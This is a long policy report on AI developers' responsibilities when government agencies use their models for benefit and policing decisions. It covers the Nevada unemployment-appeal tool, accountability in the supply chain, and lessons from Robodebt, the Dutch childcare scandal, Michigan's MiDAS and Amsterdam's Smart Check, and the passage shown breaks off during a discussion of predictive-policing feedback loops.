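# What AI developers should require, refuse and monitor when governments use their models on citizens

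## Who stands between an AI developer and the citizen

Public bodies in many countries now use AI models in decisions about individual people, such as whether a claimant gets a benefit, whom the police look at, and which posts an authority flags. Most of these bodies buy a model rather than train one. It is often a large language model (a system that produces text in response to written instructions), and they adapt it to a task its makers may never have considered. The developer is the company that trains the model and sells or releases access to it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model, such as a benefits agency or a police force. Between them there is often an integrator, a contractor or cloud company that builds the model into the product the agency buys. A person whose claim goes through the system does not choose any of these organisations.

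The developer's obligations to the citizen depend partly on what the developer can see and change from its place in the chain between them, which varies by contract.

### An unemployment appeal in Nevada

A Nevadan who disputes a decision on unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee, a state employee who hears evidence and testimony and then issues a written ruling. After the pandemic, the state had a backlog of more than 40,000 such appeals and turned to Google for an AI tool. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the design in 2024. The referee still holds the hearing. The tool then takes the transcript and documents, retrieves relevant passages from a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals, and drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim. The referee signs the draft or, if they disagree with it, rewrites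 it, in which case the agency looks into the discrepancy.

Accounts of the project's progress conflict. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) described the tool as already in use. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, claimed a cut of up to 75% in turnaround time. But in March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the department was still testing the tool on old appeals because it had not been accurate enough, and that the launch was some weeks away. The tool had cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents. The department's director said it had since fixed these faults. The speed figures from 2025 probably describe trials.

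Google is both developer and cloud company here. It sees less than one might expect: according to an agency spokesperson whom Gizmodo quoted, the contract denies Google access to personally identifiable information and bars it from using the confidential data for other purposes, and the state controls the encryption keys. What Google can change is the model, and with it every draft at once. It answers to the state, through a contract term under which state workers must judge the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten. A tool that met this term exactly would still hand referees 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals. (For comparison, a Yale and Stanford study that Gizmodo cited found that legal research tools of similar design gave incorrect or misleading answers 17 to 33% of the time, though those were products of 2024 doing a different job.)

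When the cloud company is a separate firm, the developer may see nothing of how an agency uses its model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data retention* states that it does not currently share customers' prompts or the models' outputs with the developers. For a few of the strongest models, AWS keeps this material for up to 30 days, and its staff may review it. If an agency buys the same model directly from the developer Anthropic, Anthropic holds the retained data. A developer's ability to notice misuse can therefore depend on whether the agency bought the model directly or through a cloud company.

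In Maryland, the chain includes another firm, Percepta, whose engineers work with agency teams to build Anthropic's model Claude into state services, according to the Maryland Governor's Office. Caseworkers are to use it to verify documents and check people's eligibility. By Anthropic's count, the state processes more than 150,000 benefit documents a month by hand. The non-profit Code for America is building similar tools for caseworkers elsewhere. How much of a claimant's file an integrator's engineers see depends on their contract, but their influence on the outcome can be large, because integrators commonly write the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any case. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in such prompts, points out that every organisation in the chain can add its own prompt and see only that one. If an integrator told the model to treat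 a missing payslip as a sign of ineligibility, that instruction would bias thousands of cases, and the developer and the caseworker might never read it. The integrator would be accountable to the agency, but only if the agency discovered the instruction.

The agency can see the whole file, and it decides whether to use the tool, on which cases, and when to switch it off. The ruling is legally the agency's. But the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation wrote in its award entry that referees "retain full authority and accountability for the final decision", which makes the most junior party with any power over an error responsible for it. The referee has the advantage of having sat through the hearing, but has limited time to check the draft. The agency's chief information officer told Route Fifty that a referee might spend three to five minutes on this; by 2026 a spokesperson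 put the review at 10 to 30 minutes.

The claimant, at the end of the chain, sees the hearing and the ruling but very little in between. The state does not ask for the claimant's consent. The claimant can appeal to a court, but a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the court cannot replace the referee's judgement with its own on questions of fact. If the model invents a fact and the referee misses it, the error could therefore stand on appeal.

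Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit to how far along the chain any one actor can see. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation at the end of the chain may not know of risks that others built in. Suppliers keep knowledge to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons; a supplier may not know it has created a risk; and some risks arise only when several firms' components are combined. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that actors tend to take responsibility only for the components they directly control.

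The agency made the decision, so it seems right that the claimant should sue the agency. That rule does much less to prevent the error, since the agency cannot inspect the model and may not control when it changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes this problem for audits, which assume that whoever explains a system also controls it. When someone else serves the model, a sound audit can go out of date because the developer has altered the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would keep the organisation that uses the AI as the main responsible party, while recognising in regulation that developers and integrators also shape the risk. That division looks sensible in the Nevada case, because the referee can catch a misreported fact from the hearing, but only Google can say what a new version of its model does differently.

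### How a government differs from other customers

A bank that uses a language model to screen loan applications is at the end of much the same chain, but a rejected borrower can try another bank, and a bank that rejects too many good borrowers loses money. Nevada has only one unemployment agency, so claimants cannot discipline it by going elsewhere. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, stresses in *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, that claimants also cannot opt out of the AI tool and may not know it is there.

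A government can also compel the supplier of a model, as well as the citizen, to hand over information. AI companies may hold prompts, whole conversations and inferences about their users, and *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes how authorities seek these records. Police can also start with a particular prompt and ask the company to identify who typed it. In one American case, the government sought to identify a ChatGPT user from prompts the user had shared with an undercover officer. Abdalla considers that request, made in a child safety investigation, properly limited, but warns that the same technique could be used for worse ends. Developers that want to monitor governments for abuse therefore face a trade-off, because a government can demand the records they keep to do so.

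A government customer can also loosen the laws that bind it, which a bank cannot do alone. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), treats states as regulators, buyers and users of AI, and gives an example of how these roles can conflict. During negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, lawmakers exempted police and migration authorities from having to publish their use of high-risk systems in a public database.

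This argument has limits, because a government is made up of many bodies that check one another. Nevada's employment agency does not write the state's laws, and some of the tool's sharpest critics are in the state legislature, where Senator Dina Neal has sponsored one failed bill on AI oversight and plans another. Constitutions and elections also constrain a benefits agency in ways they do not constrain a bank.

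Finally, a government can punish a supplier that displeases it, and this can affect the supplier's work for other governments. When Anthropic disagreed with the Pentagon in 2026 over limits on the use of its models, The Baltimore Banner asked what this meant for Maryland's benefits project. The state's information technology secretary replied that the project used no federal money, but that Maryland would have to check whether the project put the state "out of compliance", and would "redirect" if so.

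Developers can also have power over the governments that buy from them. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights observes that because only a few large companies develop AI, public buyers can become locked in to one supplier, and that they often lack the expertise to question a vendor's claims. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* adds that the United States, and increasingly Britain, now approach AI companies as customers and business partners rather than as regulators. A developer may therefore have more bargaining power with a small state agency than with a defence ministry, and it is reasonable to expect more of the developer when it deals with the agency.

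### Whose intentions the model serves

When a benefits office uses an AI system, several parties direct it. The developer shapes the model in training, the integrator and the agency add standing instructions, and an official submits the case. The claimant gives no instructions, and their words enter the system only as material to process, as a payslip would. This is more complicated than the simplest case in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. In that case, one person gives an instruction, and the question is whether the system does what that person meant.

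Two things can then go wrong. The model may cite a statute that does not apply, an error that nobody wanted and that testing may reveal. Or it may do exactly what the agency asked when the request was unfair, such as reading every doubtful document against the claimant. A more obedient model carries out unfair instructions more effectively, so protection against them has to come from the law, the official who signs, or limits the developer set beforehand.

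### Requiring, refusing and monitoring

A developer has broadly three ways to set and enforce such limits. The first is to require something of the customer as a condition of access. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), for instance, requires organisations that want the company's most capable models to let their prompts and outputs be kept for 30 days. On Amazon's service, requests from customers who have not allowed this fail.

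A developer can refuse by withholding its model from a customer or a use, or by training the model to decline certain requests. The best-known case is Anthropic's rejection of the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms. States can also refuse to use AI. The UN human rights office recommends that they refrain from using it in welfare and law enforcement where they cannot effectively mitigate the risks, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*.

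Monitoring means examining how customers use the model. The developer can do this itself or leave it to a cloud company. Google Cloud, for example, monitors for abuse to check that its customers follow Anthropic's terms when they use Anthropic's models.

Anthropic explains its 30-day rule by citing attacks that become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt, or a campaign of espionage or data extortion. Monitoring designed to find such attacks would probably miss a wrongful denial of benefits, because each request would read like ordinary office work and the evidence of error would be in a wage record or a hearing that the developer never saw.

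### The law in outline

Many legal systems give a person who loses a benefit some right to know the reasons and to challenge them. In the United States, the leading case on benefits is the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Courts applying it weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk that the procedure will wrongly take it away and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's interest in efficiency. Driscoll argues in The Nevada Independent that a five-minute draft and a hurried check do badly on this test. The agency would answer that long delays harm claimants too, and that a referee still decides. With generative AI, the tool that suggests the outcome also writes the reasons for it, and fluent reasons do not prove that anyone weighed the evidence.

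The EU's AI Act divides duties between a "provider", which develops an AI system or has one developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a "deployer", which uses the system under its own authority. Systems that assess eligibility for public benefits count as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee the system. Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027. The Act's provider is often not the AI developer this report addresses. An integrator that sells a finished eligibility tool under its own name is the provider of that tool, while the company that trained the general-purpose model inside it has separate duties,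 chiefly to supply documentation to those who build on the model.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011, reach further up the supply chain. They create no new legal obligations, but they apply to every company, over and above national law and regardless of what the state itself does, and they count state bodies among a company's business relationships. The official commentary, in Shift's online edition of the *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, distinguishes three situations. A company that causes a harm must stop it. A company that contributes to a harm must end its contribution and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever does the harm, to reduce what remains. If a company has not contributed to a harm but the harm is "directly linked" to its products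 through a business relationship, it should still use its leverage, and try to gain more if it has too little.

Under the Principles, a company that contributed to a harm should help to put it right, but a company that is only linked to the harm is not required to. If Google's tool drafts a wrongful denial and a hurried referee signs it, it seems fairer to say that Google contributed to the harm. A developer has a stronger case for calling itself only linked if its model reached the agency through two other firms and ran under prompts the developer never saw. That case weakens if somebody tells the developer what is happening and it keeps supplying the model unchanged.

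John Ruggie, who wrote the Principles, held that a company must keep the option of ending the relationship, especially where abuses are severe and there is "no progress" within a reasonable time (Ruggie, 2016). The commentary adds that a company should first consider what harm its departure would do. That harm may be considerable at a benefits agency, where withdrawing the model during a backlog would make claimants wait longer for their money.

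## How automated welfare systems have wrongly accused people

The best-documented cases of harm from automated welfare decisions did not involve language models. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread annual tax figures evenly over the year. Michigan's unemployment agency used fixed rules, and the Dutch tax authority and the city of Amsterdam used older statistical models that ranked applications by risk. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) describes how such profiling has harmed people in nine countries, from Chile to Sweden.

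Unlike Nevada's tool, a formula cannot cite the wrong statute, and anyone with a calculator can reproduce its result. The causes that carry over to language models lie mostly in how agencies used the systems. They fed in data that did not measure what was relevant under the law, treated a mismatch between two records as a sign of dishonesty, and left the person to disprove the accusation, often without explaining where the figure came from. Automation also removed the limit that staff time had placed on how many people an agency could treat this way. A language model trained or prompted with past decisions can repeat the prejudices in them, as a risk score can.

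### Robodebt

In Australia, the benefit a person receives for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight, but the welfare agency's tax data showed income for the whole year. For years the agency had compared its own records with the tax data by computer, which turned up roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest. In July 2016 the agency began to automate the rest of the work. If a recipient did not supply other figures, the new system spread the annual income evenly across the fortnights, recalculated the benefit and issued a debt. At full capacity it could send 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the cases staff had investigated in a year.

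This method is called income averaging. A person might earn A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. They truthfully report no earnings while on benefits. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits.

To illustrate the size of the error with simplified figures rather than the real rates, suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would cut the benefit by A$450. For 13 fortnights of benefits, the agency would demand A$5,850 from someone who owed nothing.

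Averaging annual income across fortnights usually overstates what people with uneven incomes earned while on benefits, because they claim in the fortnights when they earn least. The errors therefore do not cancel out across the population. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for the later inquiry, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method assumed stable earnings throughout the year. That assumption is poor for people without standard full-time hours and worse for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

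Recipients could correct the figure if they had the evidence. But *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the inquiry by the Australian regulator APRA, notes that the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year. Some debts were older than the period for which the tax office asks people to keep records. The notices did not explain how the agency had calculated the debt.

The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and in April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman asked for clearer letters and a full evaluation before any expansion. Numerous tribunal decisions struck down the use of averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each decision applied only to the case before the tribunal, and the agency went on averaging other people's income. It stopped in November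 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court case that the practice was unlawful.

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. It had budgeted for savings of A$1.5 billion. By September 2019 it had spent A$606 million to recover A$785 million, most of which it later had to refund.

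The Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Commissioner Catherine Holmes had expected to find out how a "patently unreliable" method became government policy, but wrote in the preface that she was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public (reproduced in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, and it referred several individuals to law enforcement agencies.

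In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a A$1.87 billion settlement of the first class action. Most of that was refunds and the cancellation of debts people had never owed, and only about A$112 million was compensation. After the Royal Commission exposed what officials had known, the claimants went back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

Robodebt estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their annual income. A spreadsheet can do that calculation, so no AI developer could have prevented the scheme and no usage policy would have covered it. But a language model could process tax records and write debt letters under the same rule, and it could apply the rule correctly in every letter. Testing the model for errors would not reveal the problem unless somebody also asked whether annual income is evidence of fortnightly income.

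### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands pay part of the cost of childcare and receive a benefit for the rest, which can cover up to 96% of the hourly rate. A 2005 law on such benefits contained no hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules when the result was unreasonable. The tax authority, which pays the benefit, read the law strictly. If a parent forgot a signature or failed to report a change in income, the authority could demand the whole benefit back. A family that had received €12,000 and could not prove that it had paid its own €500 share might have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

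The tax authority used a risk classification model to choose which applications officials should check by hand. This statistical model was trained on earlier applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors. It gave each new application a risk score based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials received the applications with the highest scores but no explanation of why those scores were high.

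The model was only one source of accusations. A separate fraud team investigated whole childminding agencies and presumed, without figures to support it, that 80% of the parents were cheats. Inspectors visited sixteen childminders from one agency and found no evidence of fraud, but the authority still classified 317 of the agency's clients, almost all of them dual nationals, as fraudsters. Parents whom officials judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence also lost access to the normal repayment plan, under which the state would have written off whatever they could not pay in two years.

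Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection of families fairer, but the authority would still have bankrupted some of the families it selected. A supplier therefore cannot judge how much harm a risk score can do from its accuracy alone, and also needs to know what happens to people with high scores.

The Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's harsh approach in August 2017, and one of the authority's own lawyers warned of unlawful conduct the same year. Journalists brought the affair to wide attention in September 2018, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. The Dutch data protection regulator fined the tax authority twice, though the money stayed within the state. The fines were €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

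Estimates of the number of victims have grown. An early estimate was about 26,000 parents, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives nearly 35,000. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, and many were still waiting for the state to assess their full losses.

### Michigan's MiDAS

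Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion after the 2008 recession, and the state auditor found that it had missed millions in overpayments. The agency hired private companies to build a system called MiDAS. It wanted the software to decide as much of each case as possible, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a later court ruling.

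*Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, sets out the process as claimants described it in a lawsuit. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records. It spread a person's income for a quarter evenly over the weeks in it, even if the person had truthfully reported weeks with no pay. Robodebt made the same error over a longer period. If the figures did not match, MiDAS sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account. One question was whether the person had intentionally provided false information, but the questionnaire did not explain what had raised the suspicion.

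MiDAS automatically issued a finding of fraud if a person gave certain answers to the questionnaire or did not reply within ten days. Because it searched six years of claims, many questionnaires went to accounts that people no longer used. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, so a US$3,000 overpayment became a debt of US$15,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds, and many people heard of the finding only after the 30 days for an appeal had passed. One claimant, Khadija Cole, first learned of the accusation from a letter that imposed a penalty of US$29,000.

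In 2016 Michigan began to re-examine fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. It first reviewed 22,427 and decided that 20,965 of them, or 93%, involved no fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The broader final review covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, according to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency reversed 85% of the findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of those in which an investigator had taken part. In total, it overturned 43,928 findings, or 70%, by MIRS News Service's count. News reports often give the 93% from the first, smaller review as the error rate of the whole system.

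These figures count people falsely accused of fraud, who may still have owed money. In most of the reversed cases, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. In others, the wages that caused the mismatch had not been earned in the weeks of the claim. The mistake was therefore often to infer intent from a discrepancy, and a finding of intent triggered the fourfold penalty.

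Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency refunded US$20.8 million. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes harms that refunds could not undo, including foreclosures, bankruptcies and failed credit checks years later. In January 2024 a court approved a further US$20 million for about 3,000 people who had sued the agency.

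### Whether the suppliers were liable

A separate group of claimants sued three companies in *Cahoo v. SAS*, filed in March 2017. FAST Enterprises configured MiDAS, SAS Institute supplied fraud detection software that fed results into it, and CSG Government Solutions ran the office that managed the project.

In 2018 the District Court dismissed the claims under ordinary product liability law. It agreed that the companies could have expected a faulty system to hurt claimants, who were its target. But Michigan law did not allow the claimants to recover economic losses on these grounds, and allowed recovery for distress only if it had caused physical injury. The warranty claims failed because the claimants had neither bought nor used the software, and the companies had promised them nothing.

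One federal claim went further because the court held that these companies might have acted for the state, which Americans must show to sue over a violation of their constitutional rights. Four years later, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2022), the District Court explained why the evidence still supported this view of FAST and CSG. Their employees worked beside state employees, used state email addresses and reported to a state manager. FAST had also agreed to build the templates for the questionnaires and fraud notices, though witnesses disagreed over whether its staff had helped with the wording. The court accepted FAST's point that the agency had decided to treat silence as fraud before the company arrived.

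The court refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected, which left a handful of individuals. In June 2023 an appeals court ruled in favour of two agency supervisors. Sutton (2023), in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, wrote that the remaining claims concerned people to whom the state had offered several protections before cutting any benefits, and that they had not shown a breach of clearly established law. In January 2024, almost seven years after the suit began, the contractors settled and the claimants dropped it (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*), so no trial decided whether the companies were liable.

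The rulings suggest that a developer selling remote access to a model faces little legal risk from claims like these. The District Court stressed that a government contract alone does not make a company part of the state. FAST and CSG were open to such claims because their people worked inside the agency, as an integrator's engineers often do today. This gives developers an unfortunate incentive to avoid learning how an agency uses their model, since knowing less makes them safer in court.

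### Why a fraud score flags so many honest people

MiDAS and Robodebt applied bad rules. A risk score can be statistically sound and still point mostly at innocent people, because fraud is rare.

Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 2% of them cheat. A test catches 80% of the cheats but wrongly flags 10% of the honest claimants. It therefore flags 1,600 of the 2,000 cheats and 9,800 of the 98,000 honest claimants. The agency receives a list of 11,400 people, 86% of whom are honest claimants.

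The general formula for the share of flagged people who cheated is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of claimants who cheat, s is the share of cheats the test catches and f is the share of honest claimants it wrongly flags. When p is small, f matters far more than s. If the test above caught every single cheat, the share of true cheats on the list would rise only from 14% to 17%. If it instead cleared 99% of honest claimants, the share would rise to 62%.

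A vendor could truthfully advertise this test as 90% accurate because it classifies 89,800 of 100,000 people correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. An agency should therefore ask how many of the people the test flags did nothing wrong. The vendor cannot answer without knowing how common fraud is among that agency's claimants.

Investigators who use a list that is 86% wrong as a starting point will still find more fraud than they would by picking names at random, because the proportion of cheats on it is seven times that in the population. The harm to the 9,800 honest people on the list depends on what the agency does next. If it only phones them, they each get a call, but if it freezes their payments, they go without money. If hurried investigators wrongly confirm the suspicion in 5% of these cases, 490 innocent people get a fraud record.

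### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system

Amsterdam knew this history when it began to design Smart Check in 2019. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it did investigate. It found no wrongdoing in more than half of its existing investigations. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and payments may be delayed while they investigate.

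Smart Check was to take over the first step, in which a caseworker decides whether an application looks suspicious. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before, and left out gender, nationality, age and postal codes. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that shows how much each fact adds to the score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city's public description of the tool, *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch Algorithm Register, states that an enforcement officer then checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated, and an employee of another department made the decision.

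The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection bodies approved the plan, but a council of benefit recipients and their advocates did not. Its members persuaded the city to drop some variables, then in March 2022 called for the project to end. They argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, four out of five people flagged by the test in the calculation above would still not have cheated.

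To measure bias, the city ran the first model on about a year of recent applications and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Whether the model looked biased, and against whom, depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the model and had the city run further tests, published these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
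|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures, the model was worse for people without Dutch nationality. On the last, it was worse for Dutch people, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. If the true rate of faulty applications differs between two groups, a model cannot in practice be fair on all these measures at once, so somebody has to choose which to prioritise. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and those with a non-Western nationality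 were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

The city corrected the model's bias against non-Western applicants by reweighting the training data. It gave past cases in which investigators had found problems less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more weight if the applicant had a Western one. It weighted cases without problems the opposite way. The retrained model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. But the gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents and other applicants, which nobody had thought to check, widened.

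The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The bias came back in the other direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Some of this may be chance, because few people in each group were wrongly flagged. The model also sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and was no better at identifying people who warranted investigation.

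Lighthouse Reports offers a partial explanation. Investigators had judged more than half of the cases in the training data worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. A model trained on the first group will flag too many people in the second. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but it would not necessarily have removed the new bias.

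In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. Its manager, Paul de Koning, told Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw that the city could not say "definitely" that the model did not discriminate, though the team had wanted another 12 months to work on it. The city put the pilot's cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

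Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers. The city had tested their decisions too, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thought it odd to abandon a model for bias and return to a biased process that nobody was trying to correct. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, considered the project wrong from the start. He argued that correcting bias on one characteristic does not correct bias against people with particular combinations of characteristics, and that a city should not judge people by statistics about others' past behaviour. He suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

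Berkers has a point about the caseworkers, but it is a better argument for correcting their work than for using Smart Check, which did not outperform them. De Zwart's alternative is more practical in one respect, because a citizen who is wrongly flagged only receives an unnecessary letter. In May 2026 a Dutch state commission took a position similar to De Zwart's on fraud and crime enforcement, recommending a halt to data-driven profiling until safeguards exist, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

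### What a supplier could have noticed

Smart Check ended after a few months because the city was looking for failures. The systems in Michigan and Australia ran for years, although a company could have seen several signs of trouble from the totals alone, without opening any claimant's file.

The outcome of appeals was the clearest sign that the system was wrongly accusing people. In February 2016 Michigan's auditor found that judges had upheld the finding of fraud in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Some reversals are normal, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and may bring new evidence. But in the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of all the agency's decisions that came before them, far less than the 92% of appealed fraud findings they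 did not uphold.

The number of accusations was another warning sign. When an agency goes from 20,000 investigations a year to being able to send 20,000 debt notices a week, either fraud is far more common than people believed or the standard of proof has fallen. Michigan's income from penalties was also a warning sign. The fund that held the penalties grew from a little over US$3 million in 2011 to about US$155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and legislators had just taken US$10 million from it to balance the budget. An agency that earns money from its mistakes has less reason to look for them, so its supplier should be slower to accept its assurances.

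In Michigan, not answering a questionnaire led to a finding of fraud. A supplier could also have counted how many people never answered, and whoever ran the online accounts could have checked whether people had opened the questionnaires. The claimants in *Cahoo* alleged that the agency failed to answer well over 90% of phone calls about appeals.

In September 2014, eleven months before Michigan switched off automatic fraud findings, the supplier CSG reported that old cases made up 33% of the agency's workload and that it expected the backlog to continue. It added that data converted from the previous system made these cases more complicated, according to Government Technology. At the time, MiDAS was deciding cases dating back to 2007.

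A developer whose model reaches an agency through a cloud company would see none of these figures today. It could require regular reports of them as a condition of sale, because counts of flags, unanswered letters and successful appeals contain no personal data. But appeals alone would have revealed only some of the errors, and late. In Michigan, only 4,955 fraud cases from the period were resolved on appeal, while 62,784 went uncontested, so more than nine in ten accused people never reached a judge. An agency can get a better estimate by having experts decide a random sample of cases afresh, including some that the system did not flag. Amsterdam's experts re-examined flagged applications before the model affected anyone, whereas Michigan began its review more than a year after it had stopped using automatic findings.

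## How police use AI and where suppliers have drawn limits

Police often use AI before they have a suspect, whereas a benefits agency knows who the claimant is before it accuses them. The AI helps police decide which streets to patrol or whose face to look for, and an officer may act on the result within minutes. Some forces now also use language models after an incident to write the report that prosecutors and courts will rely on.

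### Predicting where crime will happen

Predictive policing software uses a force's crime records to estimate where the next crimes are most likely. The best-known product, PredPol, which was renamed Geolitica in 2021, used mathematics from the study of earthquakes. Each recorded crime temporarily raised the expected rate nearby, as a tremor raises the chance of aftershocks. Police have a good reason to start from past records, because crime is concentrated in certain places. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites research from Seattle in which half of all reported incidents over 14 years occurred on 4.5% of the city's blocks.

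Police records include only the crimes that police found or somebody reported. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the consequences with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and send their one officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the police add another ball of that colour.

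Suppose the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, and the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to either area. Over the next 100 days the officer goes to A about 60 times and finds 6 crimes, and goes to B about 40 times and finds 4. The urn now holds 66 red balls and 44 black ones, which is still 60% red. In general, the chance that the next new record comes from A is

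n_A × a / (n_A × a + n_B × b)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of existing records and a and b are the true chances of finding a crime on a visit. If a and b are equal, this is simply A's existing share of the records. The police will never learn that the two areas are alike.

Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates differ even slightly, say 10% in A and 11% in B, the urn eventually sends every patrol to B. From an even start of 50 records each, though, it would typically take more than a trillion recorded crimes before B received nine patrols in ten. The process is much faster if old records are dropped, as they were when PredPol trained on a limited window. In a simulation with drug crime data from Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues started the urn with 609 records for one area and 379 for another and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 simulated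 days, the urn moved towards sending all patrols to the first area, whose correct share was 56.7%.

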